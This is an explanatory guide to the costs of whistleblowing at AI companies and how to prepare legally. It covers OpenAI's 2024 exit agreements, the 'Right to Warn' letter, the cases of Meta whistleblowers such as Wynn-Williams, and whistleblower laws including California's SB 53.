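# Preparing for the personal costs of whistleblowing at AI companies

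## What binds AI company staff, and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

Whistleblowers are people who know an organisation from the inside and report danger or wrongdoing. Whistleblowing at companies that build advanced AI became a public issue in 2024, when a dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts, and then an open letter from thirteen current and former employees, showed outsiders what staff had to sign.

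Suppose an insider sees a company launch a model before its safety testing is finished. There may well be no law against the launch. The insider has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, and most of their wealth may be in company equity. According to Business Insider, startup staff accept relatively low starting salaries in exchange for equity that could be worth millions years later. A warning can therefore breach the agreement without being legally protected, and it can cost the insider most of their wealth.

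The vocabulary comes partly from whistleblower law and partly from employment contracts:

- A *whistleblower* is a person who reports danger or wrongdoing at an organisation that they know from the inside, such as an engineer who tells a regulator that her employer skipped a safety test it had promised.
- A *channel* is the recipient of a report: someone inside the company, a public authority, or the press and public. The engineer could go to the compliance team, to California's attorney general or to a newspaper.
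- A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the reporter, given its content, its recipient and the reporter's status. A report of suspected fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, can qualify where the same story told to a newspaper may not.
- *Retaliation* is punishment for a report, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or a bad reference. A manager who takes the engineer off her project because she complained is retaliating.
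- A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing a company's confidential information, for instance the test results of an unreleased model.
- A *non-disparagement agreement* is a contract that forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. A former employee under one could not safely post that the company's published safety report is thin.
- *Vested equity* means shares or similar units that an employee has already earned; people normally lose unvested equity when they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI after four months, left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
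- *Arbitration* is a private procedure that replaces a court when a contract requires it. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts.

Vesting dates differ between employers and change often. OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was dropping its six-month wait for equity to vest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), so a new hire there would no longer face the choice Coxon faced. The 2024 OpenAI affair was worse in that it concerned equity people had already earned.

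### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI received an exit agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw a copy, wrote that it barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the NDA existed (quoted by Willison, a software blogger). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

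In two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents given to departing OpenAI employees expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. When one employee declined the first version and took legal advice, the company stopped talking about cancelling his equity and tried another form of pressure, according to the extracts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

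An ordinary severance deal offers extra money in return for silence, but here the company offered people what they had already earned. For that reason, a California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", a remark Business Insider repeats. The secrecy clause also kept the arrangement going, since those who had signed could not warn colleagues about the terms they would face. Such terms appear to date back to 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

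Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasts of AI progress, and he announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. His first posts did not mention the contract, but on 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had not signed it and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He had no particular criticism ready, and wrote, "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." Refusing did not free him entirely, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied. Anyone in his position has to consider both the agreement signed on joining and the one offered on leaving.

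OpenAI reversed itself soon after Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May. By her account, the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologised, and said that he had not known about the clawback terms. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that it was sorry for the distress.

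Kokotajlo risked about $2 million but did not forfeit it in the end, though many retellings say he did. AIWI's case study still describes the equity as forfeited, and Kokotajlo himself had good reason to think it was gone when he wrote his comment in May. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a more careful account, in which he "gambled the money" and the company backed down under media coverage. (Koch is one of AIWI's two leaders.) The evidence that he kept the units is OpenAI's notice. OpenAI also told CNBC, in a statement quoted by Quartz, that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including those who did not sign. That may well be true, but people with seven days to decide could not have known it, and the threat worked on most of them.

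OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so those whom the company had also promised not to criticise remained bound. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release, against an estimate of more than 500 who may have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, drew attention to how few had spoken. Silence is poor evidence of whether someone is still bound, since a person free to talk may have nothing to say. A former employee can't rely on press reports about other people's release letters and needs their own to confirm that they have been released.

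Anthropic's severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's. After LessWrong users raised this in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, would not enforce the old ones, and left people free to say that they had signed. These promises were all voluntary, and as the legal site Lawfare pointed out, they did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose such contracts. Any other AI company could still propose them.

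### The letter of 4 June 2024

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after reading the Vox story and went on to represent a group of insiders free of charge. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, organised the group, which published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024.

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The six who withheld their names were two former OpenAI employees and all four signatories who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

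"Right to Warn" argues that AI companies hold non-public information about their systems' abilities, their safeguards and the risks of harm. They have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Current and former staff are therefore among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough, because it centres on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who reports fraud can rely on a statute, but one who reports that a lawful model might help someone build a weapon may have no such protection, even though the danger is much graver.

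The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by touching vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. Set up a way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body, with anonymity that they can verify.
3. Let staff take such concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
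4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the hard one, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential material unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they wrote, staff should stay free to go to the public. The effect of the request depends on who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, which the letter does not specify. Executives have a fair worry that, as Transformer puts it, staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. But if a company alone judges its own process, it can always find it adequate, which leaves employees in the position the signatories complained about.

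OpenAI's reply addressed little of this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep engaging with governments and others. She pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff, open since April 2024, and to a new safety committee. The hotline meets part of the second request, but reports go to the company rather than to an independent body. Google did not respond to requests for comment. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments, given the commercial pressure to move fast.

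### From the letter to published policies

In July 2024 OpenAI insiders filed a narrower complaint with the SEC, alleging that the company's NDAs broke federal whistleblower rules because they appeared, in effect, to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. The complaint had a stronger legal basis than the letter because it relied on existing law. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar reports to regulators. Five US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month. It is not publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

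Three months later OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, a three-page document. On 30 July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, *Publish Your Policies*, to get the rest of the industry to do the same, and the Whistleblowing International Network joined it (WIN, 2025). A published policy lets staff compare employers and lets lawyers find gaps, but it does not show that the system works, so AIWI also asked for figures on how many reports companies receive and what happens to the people who make them. Some insiders do not know what their own company offers whistleblowers. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one who said, in an anonymous AIWI survey, that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

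Anthropic was the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy, in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Other misconduct falls under documents that Anthropic had not released (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. The latest dated count, in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), lists xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as still having no published policy. On that evidence, OpenAI's full policy and Anthropic's partial one are the only ones public in late 2026.

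OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation to include quiet forms such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Staff may report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. However, the policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, and only its appendix for the European Union mentions limited circumstances in which the law may protect public disclosure. Concerns about AI safety are handled separately from misconduct, through a review that the company says is not a formal investigation. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy, it added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. On paper, then, staff can raise concerns internally or with outside authorities, but they are mostly barred from going public, which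 falls well short of the letter's third and fourth requests.

AIWI judged that the revision wholly or partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations. Its main remaining objection is that where the promise not to retaliate goes beyond existing statutes, it may be voluntary, so an employee might not be able to enforce it in court. The line between retaliation and discipline is also easy to dispute. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026, they blamed its corporate interests, while the company cited a "breach of trust".

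AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally, citing the fact that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This figure shows that people who use a company's own channel can still face retaliation, but it doesn't establish that doing so raises the risk. About three quarters of those who won SEC awards had also reported internally first, so a high share would be expected even if internal reporting carried no extra danger.

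The 2024 argument over what AI company staff can say publicly continues at Google DeepMind. In November 2026, researchers there were asking to be released from their NDAs so that they could discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in the London office.

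Most of the seven people who signed the letter by name have done well since. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. William Saunders, who testified to the US Senate in September 2024, now works at Anthropic, as does Ziegler. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Carroll Wainwright has a technical job at an organisation he does not name. Ramana Kumar leads an open-source software project, but his current employer is unknown. These seven are a poor guide to other people's risk, because six of them had already left or were leaving the company they were criticising, and they had skills that other AI safety employers wanted. What happened to the six anonymous signatories is not publicly known.

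## What speaking out has cost people

Much of the public evidence on what happens to technology workers who blow the whistle comes from social media companies, especially Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Outcomes have ranged from a book and many job offers to years without work.

### Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen

Facebook fired Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, in 2020. She had spent much of her time there tracking fake accounts that politicians in countries such as Honduras and Azerbaijan used to mislead their own citizens, and she thought the company was slow to remove them. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook had offered her $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement. She refused and posted a long farewell memo on the company's internal network. She also put a copy on her own website,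 which her web host took down after Facebook complained. The memo soon leaked, so Zhang did not choose when her story reached the press.

Frances Haugen, a product manager, resigned from Facebook in 2021 and took tens of thousands of pages of internal research on the harms of Facebook and Instagram. By the time she revealed her name that October, she had a media team and lawyers from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid. She also had savings from her years at Google and Facebook and from some lucky cryptocurrency investments, according to a December 2025 newspaper report republished by the Nigerian site News Express. Even so, she watched YouTube videos about people who live in vans to reassure herself that she could get by. Haugen later wrote a book, started a non-profit and gave paid talks, and several social media startups have offered her jobs.

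These two cases can't show whether preparation made the difference, because Haugen and Zhang differed in too many other ways. Haugen had legal advice before the first story ran, chose when to go public and did not need a salary soon afterwards, whereas Zhang had already lost her job. But Haugen's documents also gave reporters months of material, and Congress was more interested in her main subject, the safety of American teenagers, than in fake accounts in Honduras. She also came second, when journalists and politicians were already prepared to listen. Savings further complicate the comparison because they pay for preparation and also make whatever follows easier to bear, so a wealthier whistleblower would probably fare better even if the planning achieved nothing.

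### Money and work

Arturo Béjar, a former engineer and consultant at Meta, had savings too, since he had joined Facebook before it went public. He lived on them while he spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* and testified to Congress about young people's bad experiences on Instagram. A year after speaking out, he advertised for consulting clients and got none. He told the paper it was "the first time in my life that's ever happened". He still lives off his savings and worries about two children's college fees.

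Yaël Eisenstat needed four years to find a job as demanding as the one she had left. She had been Facebook's head of election integrity, and in a 2019 op-ed she accused the company of letting political operatives mislead people with its advertising tools. (Meta has argued that its policy avoided censoring political speech.) Senior managers at other organisations would interview her and then stop replying. One institution courted her for months, then turned her down on the day it announced a large donation from the philanthropic organisation run by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife. Eisenstat felt sure that she had been blacklisted, though she doesn't believe that Zuckerberg set out to block her. Employers seldom explain why they stopped calling, so applicants in her position can rarely find out whether they were blacklisted, and it is very hard to take this kind of loss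 to court. Eisenstat got by on consulting during her search and now directs policy at Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre.

Speaking out led Anika Collier Navaroli to change professions. She testified to Congress about how Twitter's executives had handled Donald Trump's posts before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. She now teaches at Columbia's journalism school. She finds the work "incredibly meaningful", but it pays less than she would probably earn at a technology company.

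Lukasz Krupski's case shows how little a legal victory can be worth. Krupski worked for Tesla in Norway and reported safety problems after helping to prevent an incident. According to the non-profit AIWI, he then faced surveillance and sanctions. He brought two cases, won both and received about £10,000. He was still unemployed when AIWI published his story in 2026, about five years after the dispute began. AIWI did not ask Tesla for its side.

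Margaux Ewen, who directs whistleblower protection at the charity The Signals Network, says that whistleblowers often never find similar work in their industry again and "have to make huge pivots". She sees many more cases than the press does, though people who are struggling are presumably more likely to ask her charity for help. An insider should therefore budget for a change of field as well as a gap between jobs.

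The circulating figure that whistleblowers later earn 7–10% less is a poor basis for a household budget. It comes without a named study, so readers can't check whom the researchers followed, for how long, or with whom they compared them. Even a sound average would hide how much losses vary. A person who earns nothing for four years and then returns to their old salary loses 40% of a decade's pay and needs savings to cover four years of living costs, while a person who moves at once to a job paying 10% less loses 10% and doesn't need those savings.

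### Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams

The most expensive legal fight so far began with a severance agreement. Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. Meta says that she performed poorly and that an investigation found her sexual harassment claims unfounded. In the *Complaint* (2026) that opened her lawsuit against Meta, she says the company fired her while she was gathering evidence for that investigation.

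On leaving, she signed an agreement that required arbitration and banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta. The two sides describe the bargain very differently. Meta's lawyers have told a federal judge that she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Wynn-Williams says that she had to sign before she could claim back more than $300,000 of business expenses she had paid herself, including luxury hotel rooms for executives, and that Meta has still not paid them. Signing was also, she says, the condition for keeping health cover for herself and two small children while she was recovering from a life-threatening complication of childbirth. Both accounts may be accurate. (Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, dates the clause to her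 hiring, but the lawsuit concerns the 2017 severance agreement.)

She later took her allegations to the SEC, the Department of Justice and Congress, and in March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta called the book "false and defamatory", according to Engadget's *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*. The company went to arbitration under the severance agreement rather than suing for libel. Truth would have been a complete defence to a libel claim, but in arbitration Meta did not have to show that anything in the book was wrong.

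Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, issued an order against the book's author, ruling that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She was not heard before he made the order. She alleges that Meta avoided the contact details it had used for years, to improve its chances of a one-sided hearing. Gowen had no power over the publishers, who had never signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

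The order stops Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, says it covers even private remarks to her husband and children. The broadcaster Emily Maitlis, who is sympathetic to Wynn-Williams, writes in *Emily Maitlis's diary* (2026) that when Wynn-Williams came to her studio after winning a publishing prize, she had to leave the room before the others could discuss what the prize was for.

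Louise Haigh, a British MP, told Parliament in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine every time she broke the order and was "on the verge of bankruptcy". At that rate, sixteen breaches would cost more than the $780,000 payout. Naik put Meta's total demand at tens of millions of dollars or more. According to News Express, Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that Wynn-Williams had not yet had to pay anything. These statements can all be true, because a claim can grow for years before anyone collects it.

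In May 2026 Wynn-Williams sat on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, and said nothing. According to her motion for an injunction (2026), she had taken steps to keep the book from being sold there, and Meta asked the arbitrator on 12 June for financial penalties over that appearance too. *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a statement from Selendy Gay, one of her two law firms, also accuses Meta of photographing her in public and demanding advance notice of her future appearances.

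She sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026, asking the judge to cancel the interim order and stop the arbitration. Her main arguments are these:

- A court could not lawfully have banned her speech in advance under the First Amendment, and an arbitrator may not grant what a court could not.
- A federal law of 2022 lets people in sexual harassment disputes reject arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute arose.
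- Meta announced in 2018 that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and should be held to that.
- She signed under duress, and the agreement is contrary to public policy.

The obvious problem with the second argument is that the alleged harassment happened before she signed. Her lawyers answer that the relevant dispute is the one over her disclosures, which began eight years after the agreement. Even a win on this point would not help an engineer who complains about unsafe AI, because that law covers only sexual harassment and assault. The First Amendment argument could help that engineer.

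Both sides argued before the judge in August 2026. Meta responded that Wynn-Williams had agreed to arbitrate exactly this kind of dispute when she took the money. According to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, the order was still in force on 2 December 2026, almost 21 months after an emergency ruling that was supposed to be temporary. In a London lecture the week before, she described such disputes as "one person against a building full of lawyers".

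Zhang, at the same company, turned down $64,000 and kept the right to criticise it. She had much less money at stake than Wynn-Williams, and perhaps less need of it, so her refusal does not show that Wynn-Williams chose badly. A signature can matter for a long time, since more than seven years passed before Meta enforced the clause Wynn-Williams had signed. She could still testify to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, a month after the order, and Stone accepts that the law protects truthful testimony under oath and information given to US regulators.

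People who have signed no such agreement can also face legal trouble. In August 2026, almost three years after Béjar became a public whistleblower, Meta tried to keep him from testifying at a trial over social media addiction because of deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that the judge refused. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* quotes the judge calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness".

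### Losing anonymity

Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, both researchers at Meta, tried to avoid these costs by using the pseudonyms "Charlie" and "Delta" when they gave Congress documents and statements about risks to children in May 2025. Meta dismissed DeFriez in January 2026 and Sevedge that May. Their lawyers call this retaliation in a letter that Senator Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, forwarded to the company with a demand for answers (Grassley, 2026).

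The lawyers think Meta could have identified the men in several ways. The committee had published their statements, which described their roles and the concerns they had raised internally. A newspaper had quoted a message that a colleague had sent only to DeFriez. Meta also knew the titles of some documents that Congress had received and kept records of which employees had opened which files. At least one document carried a watermark code unique to the employee who had opened it.

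This is one side's case, and it is circumstantial. Meta told DeFriez that a reorganisation had eliminated his role. The lawyers say that both men had excellent reviews and that each was the only person on his team who lost his job at the time. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employers can identify people in these ways, and AI companies are no exception. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information.

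### How typical the known cases are

The broadest collection of cases from AI and technology companies is AIWI's, last updated in March 2026. AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading companies and found more than 70. It then kept those about AI safety or the companies at the frontier of AI, and has published 22 so far, six with names and sixteen anonymous. The named people are Haugen, Krupski, Daniel Kokotajlo (with the other "Right to Warn" signatories) and three others:

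- Jack Poulson resigned from Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China.
- Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.
- Shane Jones warned in 2024 that a Microsoft image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures.

Three of the six people founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account. Jones still works at Microsoft, and Krupski cannot find work. AIWI concludes that personal outcomes vary but "are not universally negative". It also reports that all six cases affected the company concerned, if only by increasing public scrutiny.

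An insider cannot work out their own odds from these numbers, because AIWI could only find cases that had become public. If 100 people raised serious concerns, ten of them became well known, and five of those ten started organisations, a review of known cases would find that half of whistleblowers become founders, although the share among all 100 might be as low as 5%. The numbers are also an unreliable guide to how often warnings change companies, since a warning that changed nothing is less likely to have made the news. Some good outcomes are missing too, because the public rarely hears about a manager who thanks an engineer for raising a problem and fixes it. So the review probably overstates how often whistleblowers become prominent, and it doesn't show how often they suffer.

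There is even less information about personal costs in the sixteen anonymous cases. All of them reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, and the disclosures are far better documented than their effects on the whistleblowers. AIWI relied on public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies, but did not contact the companies.

### Isolation and health

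Several of these people were surprised by how their colleagues reacted. Some of Navaroli's former colleagues supported her in private but did not want to be seen with her, and others felt she had betrayed them by criticising a big technology company's safety work. She said she had not been prepared for how far people in her own field, trust and safety, would shut her out. AI safety is also a small field where many people know one another, so an insider there could face something similar.

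The strain can start well before anyone loses a job. DeFriez learned from his manager that human resources had apparently been monitoring him for seven months. His lawyers say the news triggered a flare-up of a chronic illness and that he had to take medical leave. For Wynn-Williams, the strain comes from the order itself. "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them," she wrote in a *Guardian* essay quoted by Wilkins, and she told her London audience that she was scared even to be speaking.

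Van der Velden and colleagues (2019) studied the mental health of 27 Dutch whistleblowers. According to a later review, *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, 85% reported severe or very severe symptoms, such as anxiety, depression, distrust of others or sleep problems, and 48% had symptoms at a clinical level.

With only 27 people in the sample, a standard calculation puts the true share with clinical symptoms anywhere from about 31% to 66%, and that range assumes the 27 were typical of Dutch whistleblowers. They may not have been, because researchers can more easily find people in long and bitter disputes than those whose cases ended quietly. The percentages also don't measure how much whistleblowing itself added, since some people in any workforce have these symptoms and some of the 27 may have had them before they reported anything. An insider can reasonably treat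 serious distress as a likely part of a long dispute, but 48% is not a reliable estimate of their own chance of illness.

Keeping quiet can be bad for people too. Béjar, who lost his consulting work and is running down his savings, says he has no regrets. He used to sleep badly because of what he knew, and now he can sleep.

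## Legal preparation before any disclosure

Whether the law protects an insider can depend on the order of their first steps. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held unanimously, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for complaining to the government about his dismissal.

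New York's general whistleblower law usually requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Some other laws differ on this, so an engineer can't know whom to tell first until she knows which law she would rely on.

### Seeing a lawyer before an internal complaint

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice. The company's lawyers are no substitute for an employee's own, because they represent the company. Conversations with colleagues or reporters don't have this privilege, and a client can lose it through carelessness. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged, because she had sent them from a work computer after the company had warned staff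 that it might read them. Privilege covers only the conversation with the lawyer, so giving the lawyer a company document doesn't make the document privileged or make it lawful to have taken it.

The first meeting with a lawyer can usually go ahead without confidential material. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only "for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Someone worried about a model that is dangerous but legal may not be covered, and the lawyer can tell them so before hearing any secrets.

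Staff on work visas also need immigration advice. Ganz and Koch warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that a dismissed worker may lose the right to stay in the United States, which makes it hard to pursue a retaliation claim there.

The advice to call a lawyer first applies to concerns that managers are likely to resist or that the insider might later take outside the company. It doesn't cover a safety researcher's routine bug reports.

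### Reading what was signed

The lawyer will want to see every agreement with the employer: the offer letter, the confidentiality and arbitration agreements from the first day, the equity plan and grant notices, and anything offered on leaving. The lawyer will also want the company policies that applied at the time. An employer can invoke an old clause long after it was signed, as Meta did when it took Wynn-Williams to arbitration.

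Some clauses are not fully enforceable as written. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting securities violations to the SEC. According to LawAI, judges sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but nobody can count on that. The threat of a lawsuit also deters people even when the company would probably lose.

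Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked on public policy at Pinterest, broke an NDA in June 2020 to accuse the company of race and sex discrimination. Pinterest said it had investigated and treated her fairly. She went on to campaign for California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, and in October 2021 she launched the Tech Worker Handbook, a free online guide for technology workers on preparing before they speak out. Under the act, an exit agreement can't stop someone from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, but this does little for a person whose complaint is about a lawful model. The employer must also allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. That minimum is short, about the same as the seven days OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024.

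### Matching the report to a law

For most staff at the leading AI companies, the first law to check is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of the law, whether they tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. That matters for safety researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), because employers in some other states can argue that they were "merely doing their job", as Ganz and Koch put it. If a California employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it.

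Section 1102.5 has two large gaps. Employers can still act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the section does not protect staff who report a danger but no violation of law, as the "Right to Warn" signatories complained. LawAI gives the example of an employee who tells the government that a lawful model could give very effective help with biological weapons, whom the section would not protect.

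California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the second hole. Its whistleblower rules, in section 1107 of the Labor Code and the provisions that follow it, work like this:

- The protection is for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most other staff are outside it.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of the listed ways: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful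 human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.
- The protected recipients are California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem.

Guides that give a threshold of 100 people describe an early draft of the law. LawAI's bioweapons example would now probably qualify if the reporter worked on safety testing. Its other example, a model that helps terrorists with conventional explosives, probably would not, however many people might die, because the law does not list that route to harm.

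SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Skipping a test promised in that framework may therefore violate the law, whereas in 2024 it was only a broken promise. An engineer outside the safety team who learns of the skipped test is not a covered employee under SB 53's whistleblower clause, but section 1102.5 could still protect her if she reports the suspected violation.

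Other laws add the following:

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. It obliges large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it leaves retaliation to the state's general whistleblower law. That law already covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with none of SB 53's listed routes to harm.
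- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028. For retaliation, employees in Illinois already have a general statute that protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger", in any industry.
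- US securities law, long in force, helps when a safety problem is also a deception of investors, for example if a company raises money on test results that its staff know to be false. By mid-2025 the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A danger that the company has described honestly to investors falls outside it.
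- The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and even public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger or a failure to act on earlier reports. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A researcher employed in San Francisco should not assume that it protects a job there.
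- The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. It would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI even where no law has been broken, and no contract could waive its protection. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably not fears about highly speculative harms.

An insider in the United States is much safer reporting first to a manager or a public authority than to a journalist. Even Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, advise American lawmakers against protecting public disclosure, because doing so would be unprecedented there. The choice between a manager and an authority is closer. A manager may be able to fix the problem in a day, but will also learn who is worried about it. SB 53 protects reports to either and does not require staff to try the company first.

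An employee can still be dismissed after making a protected report, and the remedy may be incomplete. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Whistleblower statutes don't explicitly mention equity. Past cases make it likely that a wronged employee could recover lost equity, but a lawyer should check this before anyone relies on it.

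### Keeping evidence lawfully

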